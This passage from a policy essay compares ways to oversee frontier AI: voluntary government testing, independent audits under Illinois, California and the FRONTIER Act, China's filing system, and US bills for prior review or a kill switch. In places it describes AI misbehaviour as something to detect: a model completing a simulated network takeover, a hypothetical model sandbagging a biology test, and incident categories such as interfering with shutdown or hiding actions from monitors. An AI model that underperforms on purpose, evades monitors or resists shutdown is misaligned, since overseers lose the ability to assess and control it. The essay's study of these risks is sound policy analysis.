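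Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its three successes show that it can carry out a complete takeover, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

The institute interpreted this result cautiously. Its test network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test showed what Mythos Preview could do to a small, weakly defended network rather than to a well-defended bank. The institute disclosed these conditions so that readers can judge the result, and it did so without publishing instructions for the attack.

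The British institute's disclosures weaken the case for CAISI withholding its results. The two bodies test similar models for similar dangers, and both work with the companies' permission. The British institute published the number of steps, the number of attempts and the main limitations when it tested a model that its developer considers too dangerous for general release. CAISI could probably do the same without giving away its tasks. The US government may hold more sensitive information about attack methods, but that is a reason to redact some results rather than withhold all of them.

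The British institute still depends on companies' goodwill. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its safety promises. The institute had no power to demand the model earlier. Publicity allowed the politicians to criticize Google, but only after the institute had lost the chance to test the model before the public used it.

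### The case for voluntary testing and its limits

A government can test for dangers that private evaluators can't safely study. Its staff can work in secure facilities and compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and of attacks by foreign states. A private evaluator without security clearance might not recognise that a model had reproduced a sensitive step in a weapon's design. Governments have this advantage whether testing is voluntary or mandatory, but companies may share more when they help write the terms.

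Agreements are also quick. The administration went from a signed order to a finished framework in 60 days, whereas the EU waited more than three years for its first AI standard with legal effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, since a seven-page private document is easier to write than a public standard that thousands of companies must follow. Officials can also adjust an agreement when models change, as CAISI did when it renegotiated its first two.

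The best argument for this arrangement is probably that companies trust CAISI. They give the centre unreleased models with the safeguards removed, partly because it can't fine them or block a launch. OpenAI has lobbied to protect the centre and asked policymakers to increase its funding. If the same tests could lead to a penalty, companies would have more reason to involve lawyers and limit what they disclose.

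But the government's treatment of Anthropic puts that trust at risk. The company gives one part of the government early access to its models while another excludes them. Officials also removed the testing centre's director over his links to the company. A developer in a similar dispute might wonder who will see its test results and what they will do with them. The Congressional Research Service adds that participants may face probing questions about architecture and training data, and that a federal store of this information would be an attractive target for hackers.

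A company can also withdraw, and it has most reason to do so when a bad result would delay an important product. Nobody has publicly reported such a withdrawal under Order 14409. Ropes & Gray think voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice, because a company that stays out while its competitors take part may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. This works only if customers, investors and journalists know who took part. The administration has kept participation secret, and so has given up much of the pressure that might have made a voluntary scheme effective.

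The order's focus on cyberattacks leaves another gap. The order does not stop officials from also testing a covered model they receive for help with biological weapons. But they can get a model below the cyber threshold only under a separate agreement with CAISSI, which a company can also decline. By May 2026, CAISSI had agreements with five major developers, but not with Meta.

The administration could easily reduce several of these weaknesses by publishing which companies took part, when officials received each model, which broad categories of danger they tested for, and whether they had enough time to finish. This would not reveal any benchmark tasks, and the president could order it without Congress.

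## Mandatory audits by independent organisations

An American developer can legally refuse to let the government test its model. A mandatory audit law would take away that choice by requiring an outside check that private organisations carry out. In stricter versions, the state also licenses these organisations and can revoke their licences.

The EU's notified bodies work similarly, but they check products against requirements listed in law. The United States has no such list for frontier models, so auditors there need something else to check against.

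### Compliance and adequacy

Auditors can check whether a company followed its own safety framework (a compliance audit) or judge whether the framework itself is good enough (an adequacy audit).

The two imaginary California developers each ran a one-day hacking test. A compliance auditor would fault the one that had promised two weeks of testing and would probably clear the one that had promised only "appropriate evaluations". An adequacy auditor could fault both for relying on so short a test.

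Auditing whether a developer kept its promises is easier to do consistently than auditing whether those promises are adequate. A compliance auditor compares the promises with records, and two competent auditors will usually reach the same answer. Judging adequacy requires deciding how much danger is tolerable, and it isn't obvious why a private firm should decide that for the public.

### The argument for regulatory markets

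Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defend a role for private firms in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). They propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI.
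2. Companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public.
3. A government can state the outcome it wants even if it doesn't know how to achieve it.
4. Private regulators that compete for clients have a reason to invest in better and cheaper methods.
5. A government can supervise a few private regulators more easily than it can supervise the whole industry.

If all five hold, elected governments keep control of the goals while specialists work out the methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, which would license verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law.

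One objection is that developers will choose lenient verifiers, as manufacturers can choose lenient notified bodies, so competition may reward leniency more than good methods. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

Hadfield and Clark recognise this risk. They argue that the government must supervise the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the required outcomes. This could work for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to count, but it works much less well for catastrophes.

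Suppose a government wants the chance of a catastrophe at each developer to be no higher than 1 in 1,000 a year. A careful verifier achieves this, while a lenient one lets the chance rise to 1 in 50. The chance that a developer avoids a catastrophe for ten years is 99% under the careful verifier (0.999¹⁰) and still 82% under the lenient one (0.98¹⁰). Officials who judged the two verifiers by whether a catastrophe had occurred would most likely see no difference between them.

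They would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead, which takes expertise that, according to the first premise, they lack. The proposal could still work, since criticising someone else's test is easier than inventing one. But the fifth premise is also weak here, because there are only a few frontier developers. A competitive market might contain nearly as many verifiers as developers, so the government would save little work by supervising the verifiers.

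### What Illinois and California enacted

Illinois passed the first state law that makes frontier developers hire an independent auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the rest of the act is largely modelled on the California and New York laws.

The audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits start a year later. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also sets rules on auditors' access and on the publication of their results, according to LegiScan's *IL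 SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its own framework (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), so a developer with a vague framework will have an easy audit. But the audit avoids a weakness of California's SB 53, whose enforcer has no inspectors and may never learn that a company skipped a test. In Illinois, an auditor should discover this from the records within about a year.

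California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, but neither seems to require developers to have an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency must certify such organisations by 1 January 2028, according to a news story on the senator's website, *California is deciding who may verify AI*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity (CIO Dive).

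California is thus building a supply of auditors before it decides whether to require anyone to use them. Its deadline for certifying verifiers is the day the Illinois audits begin, so a developer looking for an Illinois auditor might treat a California certificate as a sign of quality.

It is less clear whether California's verifiers will judge compliance or adequacy. CIO Dive describes their job as assessing compliance with state law, which under SB 53 mostly means compliance with a company's own framework. But SB 813 also sets up working groups to help identify safety standards, and a verifier that applied those standards would be judging adequacy.

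### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Congress is considering both kinds of audit in one bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

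| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; register; have a compliance audit every year |
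| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Have a licensed verifier assess adequacy continually |

Because of the spending test, the bill's middle tier covers some laboratories that California's does not. A laboratory that spent $2 billion while earning $60 million would count as large under the bill, but its revenue would be too low for California's main duties to apply. The bill's definition of a critical incident is also wider than California's because it includes any "loss of control" of a model, which seems to cover the attack on Hugging Face.

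Each year, the auditor reports whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so each framework would have to contain some real commitments.

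The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. It covers models the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

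This standard could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. If the verifier multiplies the probability of catastrophe by its cost, the benefits outweigh the risk if that probability is below 2% a year. One verifier might estimate 1% and approve, while another estimates 3% and objects, and no existing test could show which is right. The bill prescribes neither this calculation nor a more precise one.

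To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods and how it will keep them up to date, and the Under Secretary must find every part adequate. This is close to what Hadfield and Clark propose, since private bodies devise the methods and compete for clients. Fathom, an advocacy group that welcomed the bill, calls the result a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill, so one organisation has helped to shape this approach in both places.

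### What follows a bad assessment

The bill sets a tight schedule for the verifier's findings.

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously, so the company can't negotiate over a draft that the government hasn't seen.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier which of the recommended corrections it has made or intends to make.
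3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the main findings and that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted report.

A developer that refuses access, misses a report or misrepresents the facts faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The penalty clause doesn't mention developers that reject the recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, but the bill doesn't specify whom those rules would bind or what penalty would apply.

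The government can act more forcefully only when the danger is imminent. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one lasts 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

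These powers leave a gap for a model with poor safeguards that poses no imminent danger. The verifier could report every six months that the framework is inadequate, and the developer could publish the reports without changing anything. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) argues more generally that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. A published verdict of inadequacy would still hurt the developer, particularly if a victim later sued or a customer had to explain why it bought the model.

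On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The new version would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These audits would matter because a company can do such work internally for months without a release that triggers a public report. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

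### Who chooses, who pays and who checks the checker

The July version of the bill protects independence by prohibiting the annual auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and by prohibiting fees that depend on the auditor's findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can pick another one the next year, so an auditor may still worry that unfavourable findings will lose it the contract.

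Licensed verifiers must show that they are independent "from the artificial intelligence industry", though their clients are the industry's largest companies. A verifier with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if it offended one and that client left. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can be much stricter because it depends less on each one. The Under Secretary's rules would at least require verifiers to disclose their sources of income.

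An evaluator's independence can also be in doubt when it receives no fee. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to the story on McNerney's website. METR spent them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, and few nonprofits could have paid for the credits. CAISSI's annual budget would cover the credits for only 25 such inquiries.

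Under the bill, the Under Secretary can check a verifier by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, and must revoke its licence if models it approved turn out to fall short. But the verifier keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This rule gives verifiers a good reason to put unwelcome findings in writing, though some may protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness.

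Victims would have little chance of holding a careless verifier to account. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by "clear and convincing evidence". A French court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP breast implants, but negligence would not make a verifier liable for a catastrophe under this bill. Few firms would become verifiers without some protection, because they would risk a trillion-dollar claim for a modest fee. But protection this broad leaves the Under Secretary's power to revoke a licence as almost the only deterrent to carelessness.

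### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control in India. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who reported to the state's environmental regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and divided 473 plants at random into a group of 240 that kept the old system and a group of 233 that got a new one for two years. Under the new system:

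- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee
- independent engineers measured some of the same emissions again, without warning the auditor
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

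Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts from the worst polluters. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more honestly under the new system, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. But the experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

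The result is a reason to doubt that professional ethics will keep AI auditors honest. It applies well to compliance audits, where a second team could check whether a company ran its promised tests on the right version of the model. Legislators could also copy the payment system, with developers paying into a fund and the regulator choosing the auditor. Collecting the money shouldn't be difficult, since New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its new oversight office.

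Adequacy is a harder case because honest evaluators can disagree. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol could report very different time horizons. Rewarding auditors for agreeing with each other might only teach them to use the same conventional method. The Gujarat auditors mostly knew how to measure soot and had a reason to lie about it, whereas an AI auditor may miss a dangerous ability through ignorance. Better incentives can reduce that ignorance only by making the auditor look harder.

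Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. If only three organisations can assess a frontier model, and one has recently worked for the developer, the regulator would have only two to choose from.

### What each level of access reveals

Even an honest auditor can only assess what the developer lets it see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access, and auditors can use the three main ones to answer different questions.

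| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | A jailbreak that works or a hacking task that the model completes | Behaviour that none of the prompts trigger |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's weights and internal activity | Abilities that the model hides or that training has suppressed | Tests that the company ran but didn't report |
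| Outside-the-box | Read code, training records and internal results; interview staff | Skipped tests, ignored warnings and changes of version | Problems that nobody at the company noticed |

Suppose a model deliberately does badly on a biology test. An auditor with black-box access records a score of 20% and may conclude that the model is harmless. An auditor with white-box access can train the model briefly on similar questions. If the score then jumps to 70%, the model probably had the knowledge already. An auditor with access to the company's records might find that the company saw the same jump months earlier and left it out of its report.

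A compliance auditor can do much of its work from records and interviews. An adequacy auditor needs all three kinds of access because it must judge both the model and the company's reasons for trusting it.

Brundage and colleagues define a scale of AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, written for AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. The first level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, the auditor sees more of the company's confidential information and takes less on trust. At the highest, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced, because the levels above the second need methods that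 nobody has fully developed.

The scale is useful because "independently audited" can describe very different amounts of scrutiny. A law could require auditors to state the level in each report, much as METR states the conditions of its tests.

The FRONTIER Act gives both kinds of auditor access to the records, personnel and systems "reasonably necessary" for the job, rather than using such a scale. It doesn't specify whether this includes a model's weights. The developer may forbid the annual auditor to copy documents or take notes, but any restrictions it places on a licensed verifier must be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report. Some restrictions are sensible, since thieves could target an auditor's copy of a model as well as the Commission's.

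Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for leaving out a channel for whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains more precisely that the bill lets any member of the public, including employees, report a critical incident confidentially, but does not protect the jobs of employees who do so. After the dismissals at OpenAI, many employees would probably want that protection before they spoke to an auditor.

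### Whether enough auditors exist

Compliance audits could probably start on time, because large accounting and consulting firms already check records and internal controls and could hire a few specialists to help read test reports. Accenture's role at Anthropic shows that such firms want the work and that they easily acquire conflicts of interest.

Far fewer people can judge whether a framework is adequate. The six-person teams that METR and Apollo have inside Anthropic and OpenAI are probably too small to do this, and Apollo's team covers only part of what an adequacy audit would involve. Teams three times as large at ten companies would need 180 specialists. Most people with the right skills work for a developer or recently did, and developers can pay them more than auditors can. Rules strict enough to ensure auditors' independence would therefore exclude many of the best candidates.

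The need for security clearances further reduces the supply of auditors. Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would have the NSA review models, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk). He is right about work that requires classified weapons knowledge, but much of an audit doesn't require any.

The FRONTIER Act partly allows for the shortage. A verifier could subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are. Developers' duty to hire a verifier would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If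 the first such licence followed in January 2028, developers would not have to hire a verifier until January 2029.

This delay avoids forcing companies to hire verifiers that don't exist, but it also means the bill's strictest duty might never start if no organisation qualifies. The very large developers would then face only the annual compliance audit. They would gain from a shortage of verifiers, and one of them, OpenAI, supports the bill. A CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", barriers that rules can create in favour of established companies. Expensive licences could create such barriers among auditors too, leaving two or three firms that no regulator could risk shutting down.

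A government that wanted audits to work by 2028 would have to pay for training and computing now. It could start by licensing organisations for narrow tasks, such as cyber tests or checks on a company's records, and combine their work into one audit. A small group of biologists could then take part without learning how to inspect a data centre. A regulator that picked auditors at random would also have more to choose from than if it relied on three general-purpose firms.

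## Government review before a model may be released

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose verifier finds its framework inadequate could publish the report and keep selling its model. Prior review gives the government more control, because the developer may not release a model until officials have examined it or the review period has ended.

Prior review requires a developer to wait for officials before releasing a model, whereas notification only requires the developer to inform them. Under the EU's Model Report requirement, for example, a company can release its model before the AI Office has read the report. Prior review also differs from a power to halt, which lets officials restrict a model that people already use. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would include such a power, and the US government has already used export controls to similar effect. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*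 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that these controls forced Anthropic to remove a model from public access.

If officials do nothing, a model that needs prior review stays unavailable, unless the law lets the company release it after a deadline. Where the law only requires companies to notify officials, or gives officials the power to halt a model, inaction leaves the model available.

### China's filing system

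China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, a category broad enough to include most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

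Formally, this resembles notification, because the older algorithm rules that Article 17 refers to let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. In practice, the CAC treats the filing as a request for permission. Baidu and several rivals opened their chatbots to the general public at the end of August 2023, after the first approvals.

A company generally goes through these steps:

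1. It tests the model against the national standard, or hires an outside organisation to do so.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, together with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. Provincial officials review the file and can question the model themselves.
4. The national office makes the final decision and adds the service to a public list.

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and largely follows a technical document from February 2024. It sets numerical pass marks, unlike the American state laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

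| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions on the safety of answers must cover 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading obscenity (8 risks)
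- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy (7)
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services such as medical information (2)

The company needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 as it likes. It also writes the questions, so it can choose easy ones, though officials can test the model with their own.

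The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. The model must answer ordinary questions about topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The company therefore has to train it to discuss politics acceptably, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

These are mostly tests of content. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb gets credit for the refusal, but the standard doesn't measure whether the model could help a user who got round its safeguards. It also doesn't include a simulated break-in or a test of whether the model evades human control. The 2024 document urged developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware and biological weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these dangers.

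The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use an unreleased model internally without a filing, no matter how good the model was at hacking.

The system does show that a government can review many AI services. According to the CAC, 302 had completed the process by the end of 2024. A model can answer 1,000 questions in a few hours, and a reviewer can mark each answer separately, whereas a serious hacking test may take weeks and require specialists to read long records of what the model did. China's experience is therefore weak evidence that a government could review dangerous capabilities at the same rate.

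Review can also leave companies unsure what they must change to pass. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first review for unclear reasons, according to an employee. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on its second attempt, but the process took months.

### Three American bills that require review

No American law requires review before release, and Executive Order 14409 explicitly excludes any licensing or preclearance requirement. On the day the president signed it, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*). His American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make review mandatory for developers.

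According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Developers would have to give the NSA their models and information on training, safety tests and plans for deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would cover more dangers than the cyber benchmark in Order 14409 but, by MeriTalk's account, not a model's tendency to escape human control.

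The duty applies before a model's first release and again after a "substantial" modification. Regulators would have to define "substantial" carefully. If it covered every update, the NSA might have to review a new version from each large developer every few weeks. But a definition limited to new models would let a company submit a modest version and add the dangerous abilities later without another review.

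The NSA has something close to a veto, because developers must carry out its recommendations before deployment and it could recommend a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer answers the charge of stifling innovation by saying that the point is to deploy AI safely and "win the race the right way".

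Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already work on nuclear weapons and biological threats. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁶ operations.

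Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and "deploy" includes publishing the weights. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas most other American proposals set a maximum fine.

S. 2938 severely punishes developers who refuse government testing, but it sets no standard that a model must pass. The department must test for dangers including loss of control, deception and harm to the labour market, then send the developer a report. The bill contains no step at which an official approves or rejects the model, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway.

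Hawley presents the programme partly as a way to find out what the permanent rules should be. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a lasting system of oversight, and the options it must consider include licensing and even nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Running the programme before setting permanent rules is sensible if officials don't yet know what standard models should meet, but it leaves the public with little protection in the meantime.

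An older bill came closer to giving the government a true power to refuse a release. Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed the evaluation, the developer would have run it, and the office would have judged the results. Officials would first have established how well a person could create a biological, cyber or similar threat without the model. They could then have prohibited the model if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risk it added to that baseline. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

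The bill authorised $50 million for the office, five times CAISSI's annual budget. It limited the evaluation to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. That limit would have kept officials from using the review to judge a model's politics, but it also excluded loss of control.

It is uncertain whether any of these proposals will become law. S. 2938 has had no floor debate, and two House committees have yet to act on Gottheimer's bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation. According to Lau and colleagues, voters in November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone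 votes, so any such law would need either President Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

### A power to halt instead of a review

The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let companies release models without government approval but require them to be able to turn those models off. It would cover only systems above $100 million in training cost and $500 million in annual revenue. The details below come from the sponsor's copy dated 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced.

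The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or returning customers to an earlier version. These matter because a sudden shutdown could itself do harm if, for example, a hospital or an electricity company relies on the model.

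The department could order such steps once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident can be any of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
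- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The scope in the bill's text differs. It would exclude a model that could cause a catastrophe but hasn't yet been involved in an incident, and would include a model that hid one action from a monitor, even if nobody was hurt.

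The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The department must revise the definitions of covered companies and covered systems by rule, so it could extend the law to models that a company uses only internally. The bill doesn't give the department the same authority over the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to remove the testing exclusion.

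A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted the bill passed before the current Congress ends. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

### When officials are late or undecided

| Regime | Time limit for officials | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|
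| China's filing system | 30 working days under the algorithm rules | Company keeps waiting, in practice |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Developer may release |
| S. 2938 | None | No rule; a developer that has met every request can probably release |
| 2024 Senate bill | 90 days | No stated consequence; only a prohibition bars release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Five days to answer a company's petition | Order remains in force |

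Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA loses control over a model's release if it doesn't finish its review on time. This deadline gives the NSA a strong reason to finish and protects developers from officials who would prefer to delay a decision indefinitely. But it also gives developers a reason to be slow in providing documents near the end of the review period. Regulations could prevent this by starting the period only when a submission is complete and pausing it while the developer owes an answer.

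A reviewer may also be undecided rather than late. Suppose that on day 60 the NSA has found no dangerous biological ability but suspects that the model underperformed on purpose. It could recommend further tests before deployment, which would cause a delay, or close the review with no recommendation and let the developer go ahead. As MeriTalk describes the bill, the choice would depend largely on how cautious the agency was.

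S. 2938 leaves more room for dispute about when a developer may deploy. A developer that has handed over everything would argue that it is complying and may deploy. The Energy Department could reply that "participation" lasts until the tests are finished, or could keep asking for more material. Because the fine is at least $1 million a day, a cautious company would probably wait for written confirmation, which the bill doesn't require anyone to give.

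The 2024 bill required a developer to evaluate its model and notify the office, but it prohibited deployment only of models that the office had already rejected. Unless regulations added a waiting period, a developer could arguably have notified the office and released the model the next day.

The AI Kill Switch Act reverses the burden because it deals with emergencies. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the department doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. If the department has made a mistake, the company could lose weeks of sales before a judge corrects it.

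The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency 90 days to review a new chemical, and a manufacturer could generally proceed if the agency did nothing. In 2016 Congress required the agency to make a positive finding on each chemical before production could start. The Government Accountability Office later found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. Companies therefore waited longer, though some of the extra time presumably went into better reviews. A regulator that must approve every application needs a larger staff than one whose inaction lets companies proceed, or applications will back up.

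### The argument for a licence

The case for prior review, or for a full licence in which silence never counts as permission, runs roughly as follows:

1. Releasing some models could cause harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Tests before release can detect the danger.
3. The government can run or check those tests in time.
4. Refusing permission keeps the danger away from the public.

The conclusion is that officials should decide before release, because a later decision would come too late.

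The premise about irreversible harm is strong for models with downloadable weights, since no order can recall the copies. It is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because a government can get the model taken offline, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's model in June shows, although it can't undo an attack already carried out with it. A law could therefore require permission to publish weights but only notification before a hosted release, with a power to halt that release. None of these bills does so, and the AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer a system through a hosted service or similar means.

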